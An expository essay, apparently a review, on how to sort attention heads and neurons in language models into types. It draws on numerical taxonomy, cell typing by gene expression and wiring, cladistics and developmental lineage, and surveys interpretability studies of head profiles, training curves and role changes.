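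Robert Sokal and Peter Sneath, the founders of numerical taxonomy, wanted one procedure that would classify any kind of organism. According to Sterner's *Well-Structured Biology* (2014), they were reacting against the kind of taxonomy described in G. G. Simpson's 1961 handbook. Simpson divided a taxonomist's work into eight steps, from choosing specimens to naming groups, but he expected "overlapping, jumping, and backtracking" and left much to the expert's judgement. Two entomologists could therefore sort the same insects by different principles.

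Between June 1957 and July 1958, three groups of researchers independently published an alternative. One of them, the anthropologist G. A. Harrison, had been studying skulls from Mount Carmel and could find no justifiable way to decide which measurements mattered for evolution. He and A. J. Cain, an expert on snails, concluded that a taxonomist should use every character (recorded trait) that does not necessarily follow from another, and weight them all equally.

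The method starts from a table with a row for each organism and a column for each character. For every pair of organisms, the taxonomist scores how well they match on each character and averages the scores. *A General Coefficient of Similarity* gives the formula:

similarity of i and j = (sum of s over all characters) ÷ (sum of d over all characters)

where s is the pair's score on a character, and d is 1 if a comparison on that character is possible and 0 otherwise. Suppose a taxonomist records 40 characters for two beetles, but one specimen has lost its antennae, so 5 of the 40 allow no comparison. If the beetles match on 28 of the other 35, their similarity is 0.8. A simple clustering algorithm then joins the two most similar organisms, treats them as one unit and repeats, which builds a tree. Cutting the tree at a chosen height gives the groups.

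Sokal and Sneath had a statistical argument for measuring as many characters as possible. They treated the recorded characters as a sample from a much larger population of traits, all ultimately contained in the genome, and expected the classification to stabilize as the sample grew. But a growing sample settles on the right classification only if the traits are drawn at random, and nobody has a complete list to draw from, for animals or for attention heads. A researcher who records a head's attention to the previous token, to the last three tokens and to the last ten has mostly measured the same thing three times, and giving the three measurements equal weight would count nearness three times.

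The main objection to the method is that no list of traits is neutral. No weighting is neutral either, since equal weights are still a choice. The formula for similarity also affects the result. Wallace and Boulton (1968) pointed out in *An Information Measure for Classification* that the measures then in use led to significantly different results.

Looking back on the method in *This Week's Citation Classic*, Sneath still described its results as "objective groupings". Haber (2008) explains that numerical taxonomists meant that once someone had fixed the data and the parameters, the calculation left no room for subjective interference, not that their similarities were free of theory. In his 1970 presidential address, *Numerical taxonomy*, Sneath said that most of the method's problems were just as severe for orthodox taxonomy, and that many of them could be investigated only with numerical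 techniques. A critic who dislikes one weight can change it, run the analysis again and show how much difference it makes, which is impossible with an expert's trained eye. This makes the method repeatable, but it can still produce poor groups.

Most taxonomists who study evolution chose other methods. Doyle (2022), in *Cell types as species*, describes the numerical taxonomists' idea of a species as "highly operational, with little explicit theoretical basis". He also repeats a well-known objection that if identical organisms evolved separately on another planet, the method would put them in the same species as ours. *Pheneticism reconsidered* (2012) reports almost universal criticism from philosophers over some thirty years, but also finds the approach in active use in microbiology and botany, and defends it as one method among several. The objection about other planets is weaker for neural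 networks, because two models trained from different seeds have no common ancestor, yet a researcher who compares them usually wants matching heads to be sorted into the same type.

### How a change of units changes the groups

Weighting measurements equally has no fixed meaning until someone chooses the units. Suppose a researcher measures three attention heads at the end of a 100,000-token text. The first measurement is the share of each head's attention on the previous token. The second is the entropy of the head's attention, which is low when the head concentrates on a few tokens and high when it attends widely. An even spread over four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits.

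| Head | Attention to previous token | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.10 | 2.1 |
| C | 0.85 | 3.0 |

(The text has to be long for these figures to be possible. A head that gives 90 percent of its attention to one token can reach 2 bits only by spreading the rest over more than 40,000 others.)

Euclidean distance, the usual measure, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each measurement. The distance from A to B is √(0.80² + 0.10²), or 0.81, and the distance from A to C is √(0.05² + 1.00²), or 1.00. A's nearest neighbour is therefore B, although most people would put A with C because both attend mainly to the previous token.

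Entropy can also be measured in nats, and one bit is 0.693 nats. The difference in entropy between A and C is then 0.69 instead of 1.00. The distance from A to C falls to 0.69, while the distance from A to B hardly changes, at 0.80. A's nearest neighbour is now C, although the heads have not changed.

The standard remedy is to divide each measurement by its standard deviation across all the heads, which removes the units. Which head is nearest to A then depends on the sample. With these three heads, A is 2.20 from B and 2.23 from C, so B is nearest. Adding a fourth head that gives half its attention to the previous token and has an entropy of 6 bits more than triples the standard deviation of entropy. A difference of one bit then counts for much less, and A is 2.49 from B but only 0.64 from C. Adding another layer to the analysis could regroup the existing heads in the same way.

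No rescaling rule determines how much a difference in entropy should count relative to a difference in attention to the previous token. To decide that, a researcher needs some reason to think that one measurement is more informative about the attention heads than the other.

### Brain cells sorted by gene expression

Neuroscientists who sort brain cells have such a reason. Nearly all the cells of an animal carry the same genes, but each cell uses only some of them. When a cell uses, or expresses, a gene, it makes RNA copies of it, and researchers can now count those copies in single cells. They record the counts in a table with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. In a 2022 review of how to define cell types, Zeng describes tables that cover thousands of genes per cell and hundreds of thousands to millions of cells.

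To sort the cells in such a table into types, analysts typically first rescale the counts, because some cells yield more RNA than others, and take logarithms so that a few very active genes do not dominate. They keep the genes that vary most between cells and compress them into a few dozen combined measurements. Then they link each cell to the cells most like it and use an algorithm to find groups with many links inside them and few between them. They repeat the procedure within each group to get finer groups, and arrange the groups in a tree by comparing their average gene expression.

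In the mammalian brain, studied mostly in mice, the first split in this tree separates neurons from other cells. The neurons then divide mostly by major brain region, and within each region by type. Some types occur in more than one region because cells migrate as the brain develops.

Zeng argues from evolution for sorting cells by gene expression. Cell types evolved, so the differences between them must be encoded in the genome. On one influential account, a new type needs its own core set of transcription factors, proteins that control which other genes a cell expresses. Biologists have found such master regulators for a number of neuron types in worms, flies and mice. A cell's expression profile includes both the genes for these regulators and the genes they control, so it reflects some of the causes of the cell's type as well as their effects. Many of the clusters based on gene expression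 also match known cell types.

If this is right, gene expression doesn't have to be a neutral measurement, because biologists have a causal theory that justifies using it. Zeng also has practical reasons not to begin with function. A neuron's physiology changes with conditions, nobody knows what many cells do, and the experiments are hard to run at scale.

Zeng acknowledges that it remains uncertain how well expression clusters match true cell types, and how finely to divide them. A profile also reflects what the cell was doing when researchers measured it, so two clusters may be one type in two states. Doyle reports that variation between cells is often more continuous than discrete, and that some researchers have given up on fixed types.

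The weights are the best candidate for a privileged measurement in a neural network. Training changes them, and together with the input they determine everything a head does, whereas an attention pattern depends on the text a researcher chooses. But comparing two heads' weights number by number does not work. Only the combined effect of the query and key weights determines where a head attends, so two heads can attend in exactly the same way with completely different weights. Two training runs can also use different directions in the residual stream for the same information. Researchers therefore have to convert the weights into something comparable first, such as their effect on each token in the vocabulary or the strength of the connections between parts.

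### Fly neurons sorted by wiring

The most thorough test of sorting by connections comes from fruit flies. Neuroscientists have mapped the fly's connectome, the complete diagram of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. *Connectivity Is All You Need* (Schwartzman, Jourdan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called NTAC that assigns neurons to types using only this diagram, without information about their shapes, positions or genes.

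NTAC describes each neuron by the types of its partners. If there are k types, a neuron's description is a list of 2k numbers, which the paper calls a degree-count embedding. The first k numbers are the synapses the neuron sends to each type, and the other k are the synapses it receives from each type. NTAC compares two lists v and w by their Jaccard distance:

distance = 1 − (sum of the smaller of v and w at each place) ÷ (sum of the larger of v and w at each place)

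Suppose there are only two types. Neuron P sends 8 synapses to type 1 and 2 to type 2, and receives 0 from type 1 and 10 from type 2, so its list is (8, 2, 0, 10). Neuron Q has the list (6, 2, 2, 10). Adding up the smaller number at each position gives 18, and adding up the larger gives 22, so the distance between P and Q is 1 − 18/22, or 0.18. Neuron R has the list (0, 10, 8, 2), and its distance from P is 0.89. All the numbers are synapse counts, so this measure avoids the problem with bits and nats. Doubling all the counts would leave the distances unchanged.

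The difficulty is that the lists depend on the types, which are what the method is supposed to find. NTAC gets round this by starting from some neurons that experts have already labelled, called seeds, and improving its guesses in a loop:

1. Give every unlabelled neuron the same arbitrary label.
2. Count each neuron's synapses to and from each label.
3. Give each unlabelled neuron the label of the seed with the closest list.
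4. Return to step 2 with the new labels, and stop after a set number of rounds (15 in the experiments).

The three neurons above show why repetition helps. At the start, nearly all of a neuron's partners have the same label, so its list contains little more than the total numbers of synapses it sends and receives. P and R each send 10 synapses and receive 10, so they look identical, while Q sends 8 and receives 12, so it looks different. Once the partners have better labels, P is close to Q and far from R.

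In the fly's visual system, NTAC labels over 95 percent of neurons correctly when experts have labelled 2 percent of them. Schwartzman and colleagues compared it with a classifier that uses the neurons' shapes. For neurons wholly within one of the fly's optic lobes, the shape classifier stayed below 50 percent even with 35 percent of the neurons labelled, but in the central brain it did about as well as NTAC. Shape is a good measurement for typing neurons in the central brain, where neurons of one type sit together and look alike, but a poor one in the visual system, where they are spread out to cover the whole visual field and vary in shape.

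NTAC can also run without labels. It begins with all the neurons in one group and adds groups one at a time. For each new group, it picks as the centre the neuron that would most reduce the total distance between neurons and their group's centre, then runs the loop above. The researchers scored the result by matching the groups to the known types in the way that gave the largest overlap. Accuracy was about 70 percent on the visual system, compared with less than 10 percent for clustering by shape. They also report 52 percent for the whole brain, with its thousands of types. That figure is doubtful because, according to a caption in the same paper, the unlabelled method was too slow to run on the whole brain and those results were omitted.

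The program had help in reaching even 70 percent. The researchers told it how many types to find, and experts had already used connections to refine some of the reference types, so part of the agreement is built in. The results show that wiring contains enough information to recover most of the experts' types, which is useful for labeling a new brain, but they are weaker evidence that wiring makes a neuron the type it is.

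In the paper, accuracy was low on a restricted set of neurons in the optic lobe because several types had indistinguishable connections within that set, although they were separable in larger datasets. A type based on wiring therefore depends on how much of the wiring researchers have recorded. When the shape-based clustering ran for longer, its groups became tighter by its own measure but matched the known types less well. Improving a clustering algorithm's score can thus move its groups away from the types a biologist wants.

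Researchers already have the complete wiring of any model whose weights they can download. But while a fly neuron has synapses with only some other neurons, every head in a transformer can read, to some degree, what every head in an earlier layer has written to the residual stream. A method like NTAC would therefore need a number for the strength of each connection. Elhage and colleagues estimated such strengths in a two-layer model by multiplying one head's write weights by a later head's read weights. Types based on these connections would separate the two kinds of induction head, although both do the same job.

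### Attention profiles

Attention patterns are easier to measure than connections. Yang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Sparse Weights*, needed to sort heads in order to shrink a language model's cache. The cache stores keys and values for all the text so far, which takes up a lot of memory when the text is long. If a head attends to only a few tokens, engineers may be able to discard most of its share of the cache.

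Yang and Li assign each attention head to one of three fixed profiles before they average anything. Sink heads give much of their attention to the very first tokens, concentrated heads attend mainly to a few other tokens, and dense heads spread their attention broadly. Most heads in the Llama models they measured are sinks, while most in Qwen3 and GPT-OSS are dense. Because the mix varies so much between models, an average over all heads would depend on which models a study included.

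They warn that the profiles "should not be read as functional head labels". One concentrated head might copy names while another matches brackets, and some of the sink heads that Xu ablated supported a task.

Even the common term "sparse" attention can refer to several measurements that can give different results. One is the number of unusually large attention weights, and another is the number of tokens needed to account for, say, 90 percent of the attention. Yang and Li prove that if a head's scores were random draws from a standard normal distribution, the number of large weights would grow only with the logarithm of the text's length, but covering 90 percent of the attention would take about 61 percent of the tokens. Such a head would be sparse only by the first measurement, but the second alone determines how much of the cache must be kept.

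A head's statistical type may also change with the length of the text. Yang and Li fitted the profiles of heads on texts of about 4,000 tokens and used them to predict how many tokens the heads would need at 128,000. The predictions were off by a factor of more than 1.5. A statistical type based on attention should therefore come with a description of the texts used to measure it.

### Neuron families and clusters of features

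Sorting neurons by activity requires choosing a text, but sorting them by weights does not. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, sorted neurons both ways, in models that were small even for 2024. Sorting by activity gave families of neurons that respond to a particular word or part of a word, the previous token, a position in the text, a grammatical feature or a topic. One family responds to single letters and has neurons for 18 of the 26 letters.

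For the weights, they multiplied each neuron's output weights by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. This gives one number per vocabulary token, roughly how much the neuron raises or lowers that token's score when active. They then looked at the distribution of these numbers. Its kurtosis is high if a few tokens have extreme values and the rest are near zero, and its skew shows whether the extremes are mostly positive or negative. Three families of neurons stood out.

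| Family | Effects on the vocabulary | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | High kurtosis, positive skew | Raises the scores of years from 1700 to 2050 |
| Suppression | High kurtosis, negative skew | Lowers the scores of tokens that contain an open parenthesis |
| Partition | High variance | Raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers the others |

These families are statistical types, but the measurements used to define them come close to describing function because they record how a neuron affects the model's output. The same families appear in all five GPT-2 models that the researchers compared, each trained from a different seed. In each model, prediction neurons become more common after about the middle layer, and suppression neurons outnumber them near the end. Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters show much the same pattern.

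Sorting neurons by activity can produce different groups from sorting them by weights. For example, a neuron that lowers the scores of years is active far more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain. Sorting by activity would group this neuron with those that raise the scores of years, while sorting by output weights would group it with others that lower them. Anyone who reports a cluster of "year neurons" therefore has to say which measurement produced it.

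A measurement can also miss a neuron's function entirely. One neuron in the last layer of a GPT-2 model had some of the largest weights in the network but almost no direct effect on any token's score, so the table of effects on the vocabulary would have shown it as doing nothing. Training had penalised large weights, so it would be odd for these to remain if they had no use. This led the researchers to fix the neuron's activity at higher and higher values. The model became less confident in its predictions, while the ranking of the correct token barely changed. The neuron makes the residual stream larger, and a normalisation step just before the output then scales everything down, which brings the logits closer together.

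A researcher can again compare SAE features in at least two natural ways, by the angle between their directions or by how often they are active on the same tokens. Features for "Monday" and "Tuesday" might point in similar directions, because the model treats both words as days of the week, yet almost never be active together. Clustering by angle would then group them, but clustering by shared activity would not. The reverse might be true of features for French text and for accented letters, if they are often active together but their directions have little in common. Both results also depend on the SAE. Its training penalises using many features at once, which favours merging properties that always occur together, so some of the pairs that would have been most strongly linked may never appear as separate features.

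### Real clusters or a continuum

Most clustering algorithms return as many groups as the user asks for, whether or not the data contain any. If someone asks for three groups of adult heights, the algorithm will return short, medium and tall people, although heights have no gaps. It may well return the same three groups on every run, so a repeatable result is not enough to show that the groups are real.

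In *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025) designed a stricter test for neurons in the visual system. They trained artificial networks to predict how real neurons respond to images or films. Each network has a shared part that extracts visual features and, for each neuron, a list of weights that turns those features into a predicted response. Neurons with similar lists respond to similar things. Earlier studies had clustered such lists for the mouse visual cortex without finding well-separated groups, but the networks themselves could have caused this result.

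Nellen and colleagues therefore added a training term that pulls each neuron's list towards the centre of a group. If distinct types exist, this pull should not make the predictions worse, and networks trained from different seeds should group the same neurons together. They measured agreement between networks with the adjusted Rand index, which checks, for every pair of neurons, whether both groupings put the pair together. The index is 1 when the groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

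They first tried the method on cells from a marmoset's retina, whose types biologists had already established. Agreement between seeds was 0.96, and the groups matched the known types almost perfectly. So the method can find real types, including rare ones, since one of the four types had only 5 of the 145 labelled cells.

In the mouse visual cortex, the pull roughly doubled the agreement between seeds compared with an ordinary clustering method. But when Nellen and colleagues tried from 5 to 60 groups, in steps of five, they found no clear peak in agreement. They expected a peak at the true number of types, if there was one. When they made the pull stronger, two-dimensional maps of the neurons broke up into clearer islands, but the predictions became much worse and agreement between seeds stopped improving. The pull was creating gaps by erasing real differences between neurons. They conclude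 that these neurons probably form a continuum, with some local structure.

This is good evidence against a single set of sharply separated functional types, and a reason to be cautious about maps that appear to show separate clusters. But the missing peak could have other explanations. If types form a hierarchy, as they do in gene expression, several numbers of groups could be equally correct. Types may also differ in ways that responses to images do not reveal. Nellen and colleagues note that in the retina, types based on function alone are coarser than those based on several kinds of measurement, and they recommend combining functional, anatomical and genetic data in the cortex too.

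Interpretability researchers could run a similar test on attention heads. They could measure the heads on several separate samples of text, cluster each set of measurements, and see whether agreement between the clusterings peaks at some number of groups. They would also need a case where the answer is known, like the marmoset's retina, to show that the test can find types when they exist.

Yang and Li tested whether attention heads fall into two kinds. They ranked each head's attention scores from highest to lowest and measured how steeply the scores fall. Heads in language models had seemed to divide into a steep group and a shallow group, so Yang and Li looked for the same division in SigLIP2, which processes images, and Whisper, which processes speech. They decided in advance to count two groups as real only if there was a deep enough trough between them, and neither model met that criterion.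 The centres of the supposed groups were 0.66 standard deviations apart for images and 1.23 for speech. As a control, they ran the same analysis on artificial data with two real groups and found a separation of 7.1, so the analysis could have detected a clear division.

Some boundaries are justified even without a gap. Yang and Li measure how steeply a head's scores fall against the logarithm of the rank, and prove that a slope of 1 separates two kinds of behaviour. If the scores fall faster than this at every rank, a fixed number of tokens covers most of the head's attention however long the text is, but if they fall more slowly, the number has to grow with the text. An engineer allocating memory therefore has good reason to divide heads near a slope of 1, even if many heads lie close to that value.

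Other boundaries have no such justification. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its activity matched that of some neuron in each of the other GPT-2 models more closely than a random baseline, by a margin of more than 0.5. In one model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified. They acknowledge that there is no principled reason to choose 0.5, and the count changes steadily as the threshold moves. A neuron that scores 0.51 has more in common with one that scores 0.49 than with one that scores 0.9, but the threshold groups it with the neuron at 0.9.

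## Sorting parts by how they arose

Most of the taxonomists who rejected numerical taxonomy classified organisms by ancestry instead. They grouped the dolphin with the cow rather than the shark it resembles, because dolphins and cows share a more recent ancestor. Sorting the parts of a network into developmental types follows a similar rule, since it groups them by how they arose. The rule is harder to apply to attention heads than to organisms, because a head has no ancestors and researchers mean several different things by its history.

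### Homology and analogy

In 1843 the anatomist Richard Owen distinguished homologous parts from analogous ones. Two parts are homologous if they are the same part in different animals, whatever their function. For example, a bat's wing, a whale's flipper and a human arm all have one upper bone, two lower bones, a wrist and fingers. Parts are analogous if they do the same job, as the wings of a bat and a fly do. Owen attributed homology to a shared plan of construction, but after Darwin, biologists attributed it to common descent.

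Whether two parts are homologous can depend on how we describe them. The wings of bats and birds are homologous as forelimbs, since the last common ancestor of bats and birds had forelimbs. They are only analogous as wings, because that ancestor could not fly.

In 1950 the German entomologist Willi Hennig turned common descent into a rule for classification, now known as cladistics. He accepted a group only if it contained an ancestor and all of its descendants. The traditional class of reptiles fails this test because it leaves out birds, although crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards. Hennig counted a trait as evidence for a group only if it first appeared in the group's own ancestor. Hair is therefore evidence that mammals belong together, but a backbone is not, because fish have one too. Taxonomists can use likeness to find a group's members, but membership depends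 on descent, so snakes still belong with the four-limbed vertebrates even though their ancestors lost their legs.

Doyle describes a consequence that philosophers drew from this. Any atom with the right number of protons is gold, wherever and whenever it forms, so the slots in the periodic table "remain forever open", as the philosopher David Hull put it. A species is closed, because an organism can belong to it only by descending from its earlier members. Functional types work like gold. Any head in any future model will be an induction head if it does the job. A type defined strictly by descent would exclude the heads of every unrelated model, however similar they were. (A selected-effect function also depends on history, but on why a part persisted, not on which earlier part it came from.)

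### Two family trees for a cell

A cell has two histories, one of them evolutionary, and they can place it in different groups. Detlev Arendt and colleagues proposed in 2016 that a cell type is a set of cells that evolve together, partly independently of the body's other cells, and are more closely related in evolution to one another than to any other cells. On this account, a cell type descends through its regulatory programme, such as the set of transcription factors that makes a retinal cell a cone. Mouse and zebrafish cones are the same type because their programmes derive from a common ancestor's.

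The other history is developmental lineage, meaning which cells descended from which within a single animal. A cone and the rod next to it may come from the same dividing cell in the retina, while a cone in the left eye and one in the right share an ancestor only from much earlier in the embryo's development.

The fruit fly's brain provides the best case for sorting cells by developmental lineage. About 100 pairs of stem cells, called neuroblasts, produce all the neurons of its central brain. The neurons arise as pairs of siblings, and a chemical signal switches on in one sibling but not the other. Neurons from the same neuroblast with the signal in the same state form a hemilineage.

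In *A high-resolution atlas of the brain predicts lineage and birth order*, Allen, Neville and colleagues (2025) tested whether an adult neuron's gene expression still reflects this origin. They combined many datasets into one of 329,466 neurons, enough to cover each neuron in the central brain almost ten times. Clustering by gene expression gave 246 broad groups. To identify the groups, they picked combinations of genes that only one group expresses, labelled the neurons with that combination in flies, and matched their shapes to the connectome. In all eight cases they tested, the group was a hemilineage, even though the clustering had used no information about lineage.

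Gene expression also preserves some of the order in which the neurons formed. Early neurons tend to express a gene called *Imp* and late ones a gene called *dati*, and few express both. Earlier experiments had established the order for one hemilineage of olfactory neurons. Allen and colleagues arranged the adult cells of that hemilineage along a gradual change in gene expression, starting from the *Imp* end, and their arrangement correlated strongly with the known order. They conclude that a neuron's hemilineage determines its broad type and its time of birth determines its subtype.

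Eight groups out of 246 is a small sample, and the researchers chose them for their distinctive genes. The atlas also has exceptions. Neurons that specialise in releasing peptides, which act somewhat like hormones, cluster together even though they come from different hemilineages, and so do neurons that use monoamines such as dopamine. For these cells, function predicts gene expression better than origin does, at least at the broadest level. Within the peptide-releasing group, the subtypes still differ in ways that reflect their separate origins.

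The neurons of the worm *C. elegans* are harder to sort by lineage. Anatomists sort its 302 neurons into 118 classes, and its cells divide in almost exactly the same way in every animal. Rapti (2022), in *Open Frontiers in Neural Cell Type Investigations*, describes it as the first animal for which biologists have mapped the nervous system's anatomy, connections and molecular content cell by cell. If lineage determined type, the link should be clear in the worm. But Packer and colleagues reported in 2019 that the match between lineage and gene expression in worm embryos rises for a time, then falls substantially as the neurons take on their final identities. Most of the separate lineages that produce the same anatomical type of cell converge on the same pattern of expression. The worm's eight dopamine neurons, for example, come from several distant branches of the lineage tree, and one pair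 forms only after hatching.

Rapti describes a mechanism that can explain this convergence. Some master regulators of a neuron's genes, called terminal selectors, stay active for as long as the mature neuron lives. Cells on distant branches can therefore end up alike by activating the same selectors. Lineage is good evidence of a cell's type when cells keep what their ancestors passed on, but poor evidence when later regulation overrides it. Researchers had to study flies and worms to learn which is true of them.

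### What a head's history could be

In an ordinary training run, the same heads exist from the first step to the last, so no head descends from another. Researchers who describe a head's history usually mean how some measurement of it changed during training, what it did at an earlier checkpoint, or which training data caused its behavior to develop.

| Meaning of "history" | Two heads belong together if | What a researcher needs |
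|---|---|---|
| Curve over training | a measurement of them rose and fell in the same way | checkpoints |
| Earlier role | they did the same job at an earlier stage | checkpoints, and a test for the job |
| Cause in the data | the same kind of text made them form | the training data, and the means to retrain the model |

These meanings can conflict. Two heads might form in response to the same text but at different times, or follow the same curve after starting with different functions.

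### The curve of a head's complexity

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, sorted heads by a curve that tracks their complexity. The coefficient in the title measures how precisely a head's weights have to be set for the model to keep predicting as well as it does. To define it, freeze all the model's other weights and consider every nearby setting of the head's own weights that changes the model's loss (its average error) by less than a small amount t. Call the volume of these settings V(t). Then

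coefficient = −log₂ (V(t/2) ÷ V(t)), in the limit as t approaches 0

Suppose a head had a single weight w, with its best value at 0. If the loss rises as w², the values of w that keep the loss within t of its minimum run from −√t to √t. Halving t shrinks this range by a factor of √2, so the coefficient is 1/2. If the loss rises as w⁴, the curve is flatter at the bottom and the coefficient is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the coefficient. A head that has memorised many details therefore tends to have a higher coefficient than one that follows a simple rule, because its weights can change less before the loss rises.

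Nobody can compute these volumes for a real head, so the researchers estimate the coefficient by disturbing the weights:

estimate = nβ × (average loss after small random changes to the head's weights − loss before)

Here n is the number of text samples and β sets how strongly the sampling avoids changes that raise the loss. The researchers fixed nβ at 30, so if the changes raised the loss by 0.2 on average, the estimate would be 6. The theory assumes that the weights have settled at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training, so they trust the ranking of the heads more than the estimates themselves.

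They computed the estimate for each head throughout the training of a small model with two layers of eight attention heads and no layers of neurons. They also classified the heads separately, by examining their attention patterns and by ablating them. Two were previous-token heads, one attended to the current token and two were induction heads. The other eleven were "multigram" heads, which memorise common sequences such as "Associated Press", including some with gaps, such as "neither ... nor".

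In the second layer, all four clustering algorithms tested separated the curves of the two induction heads from those of the six multigram heads. When set to find more groups, the algorithms also paired the two heads that specialise in closing brackets and completing constructions like "neither ... nor". The separation was less clean in the first layer, where one multigram head was grouped with the previous-token and current-token heads when there were only two groups.

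Wang, Hoogland and colleagues say they could not have clustered the heads confidently from the final values alone, so the curves over training evidently contain information that the final values lack. But they had only eight curves per layer, too few for the standard measures of cluster quality to work, so they chose the number of groups by eye. When they applied the groups to three more training runs, most heads were assigned correctly, but in one run a previous-token head was grouped with the current-token heads, and in another the current-token head did not stand out.

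A cluster of curves is still a statistical type, with measurements taken over time, and it has the same problems with units and distances as any other. It could also group heads that learned unrelated things on the same schedule. Conversely, heads with the same function can have different curves. One induction head in this model formed several thousand steps before the other, and the algorithms separated the two when given enough groups.

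Curves may be more useful for finding parts than for defining types. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that help a model tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". At every checkpoint of the smallest Pythia model, they measured how much each head attended from "lamb" to the word before it. The attention of two heads in one layer rose roughly in step with the model's ability to distinguish meanings, and ablating the heads identified this way reduced that ability. But the heads in this model were far less reliable when the clue's position or part of speech changed, as in "marinated kind of lamb", so their function was less general than the curves suggested.

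### Heads that change jobs

Two of the bones in a mammal's middle ear were jaw bones in its distant ancestors. Comparative anatomists count them as homologous to jaw bones in lizards, although they now transmit sound. An attention head that changes function is a similar case, except that the change happens within one training run rather than over many generations.

The function-vector heads that began as induction heads are the clearest example. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* identifies function-vector heads by testing how each head's output affects the model's answers. Yin and Steinhardt gave a model ten examples of a task and recorded each head's average output. They then shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and inserted the recorded output of one head. The head's score is how much this helps the model give the right answer.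 They tracked the scores across eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000.

This order partly explains why they saw no function-vector head become an induction head. Such a head would have had to acquire the later function and then lose it, which could happen too briefly to show up in eight checkpoints. Even so, the pattern held in models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

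It is less clear what happened to the heads that changed. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone, which a head abandons once it has learned something better. They also consider that these heads may do both jobs, and that their induction scores fall only because their attention now serves several purposes. Against this, they point out that ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores still badly damages the model's ability to learn from examples. That shows that heads without a significant induction role matter, but not what the converted heads still do. A more direct test would ablate the converted heads at the last checkpoint and check whether the model gets worse at continuing repeated strings.

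Some function-vector heads never had a high induction score, so a rule based on earlier roles would split function-vector heads into two types, just as a rule based on lineage would split the worm's dopamine neurons. The split doesn't help someone choose which heads to ablate to stop a model learning from its prompt. But it would matter to someone who wants to prevent function-vector heads from forming, because blocking induction heads early in training might stop one group but not the other.

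Earlier roles can also be too common to be informative. In the two-layer model, both previous-token heads started out predicting ordinary sequences of tokens. So did a third head in the same layer, which completed words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transient" at step 8,500 and helped to match brackets by the end of training. Sorting these heads by their first role would be unhelpful, because it would group them with the multigram heads, which kept that role.

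Jobs can also move from one head to another. Early in training, a head in the first layer of the same model predicted the word "ago" in phrases like "two years ago". By the end, a head in the second layer had taken over this job, although it had shown no sign of involvement before. The first head still predicted "ago" only where it completes a longer word, as in "Santiago". The job has a continuous history, but no single head did it throughout, so tracking the job gives a different account of what developed from what than tracking a head does.

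Role changes also occur in larger models. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied the 1,024 attention heads of OLMo-7B at 40 checkpoints and in the finished model. For each of 160 facts, such as that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, they traced which heads contributed to each token of a sentence stating the fact. They gave each head the broadest role it qualified for: contributing to the text in general, to the names of entities, to the answers for one kind of relation, or to the answer for a particular fact. The number of heads with any role grew from 113 to 423.

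General heads were the most stable, and fact-specific heads changed the most. The overlap between the fact-specific heads at the last checkpoint and those in the finished model was only 0.2, where 1 would mean that the two sets were identical. If the sets were the same size, they shared about a third of their members. The low overlap is less surprising given that the last checkpoint was at step 200,000 of 651,581, with more than two thirds of training still to come. A head could also count as fact-specific because of a single fact, so a small change in its contribution could add it to the set or remove it.

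Hakimi and colleagues found that the layers of neurons between the attention layers changed roles less than the heads did. But they set the threshold for a role at 0.1 for heads and 0.9 for these layers, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Heads still changed roles often enough that a label given to a head at one checkpoint may not hold at a later one.

### Changing what a part grows from

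To establish which training text produced a head, researchers have to change the text and train the model again. Knowing that the head formed when the model began to repeat strings is not enough. A group at the research organisation Timaeus has done this by mapping how a small model's structure develops and then altering the training data to change that development.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, drew the maps, using the same two-layer model as the study of complexity curves. They measured each head's "susceptibility" to each token in its context. Roughly, they made many small random changes to the head's weights and recorded how each change affected the model's average loss and its loss on that one token. If the changes that hurt the model overall hurt this token even more, the head helps to predict the token, and its susceptibility is negative.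 If they hurt it less than average, the head works against the token, and its susceptibility is positive. In symbols,

susceptibility = −Cov(rise in average loss, loss on the token − average loss)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. With 16 heads, each token gets a list of 16 numbers. A program called UMAP then placed tokens with similar lists near each other on a map.

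The map is long and thin, and by the end of training different kinds of token occupy different parts of it. Tokens that repeat an earlier sequence moved away from the rest as the induction circuit formed. A group of spaces and line breaks grew out from the body of the map into a "spacing fin", which the researchers link to a previously unknown mechanism for counting spaces. The maps from four training runs looked much alike. Because UMAP can distort distances, the researchers relied only on large features that they could confirm in the original numbers.

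In the comparison with embryology, tokens in context correspond to cells, and susceptibilities to gene expression. The map therefore sorts inputs by how the heads respond to them, rather than sorting the heads themselves. A fin on the map is evidence that some heads respond distinctively to a kind of input, but it is not a part of the network.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) then tried to change these structures. They first replaced every run of spaces in the training text with a single space and trained a new model. The spacing fin lost its shape, and its tokens spread out towards one end of the map. Next, to create a new structure, they gave each closing curly bracket in the text an even chance of becoming a run of up to 50 brackets. The model trained on this text developed a new fin for brackets, ordered by how many brackets came before, just as the spacing fin was ordered by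 the number of spaces.

They chose those two changes by looking at the map, but for induction heads they calculated the change. If χ is the table of susceptibilities, a small change dh in the weight of each training token should alter the model's internal measurements by

dμ = χ dh

To get a desired change dμ, one solves this equation for dh. For the induction circuit, the solution is to reweight tokens that score strongly on one particular pattern in the table. Most of these tokens repeat an earlier sequence. Wang and Murfet trained four models at each of four settings, in which the strongest of these tokens counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual.

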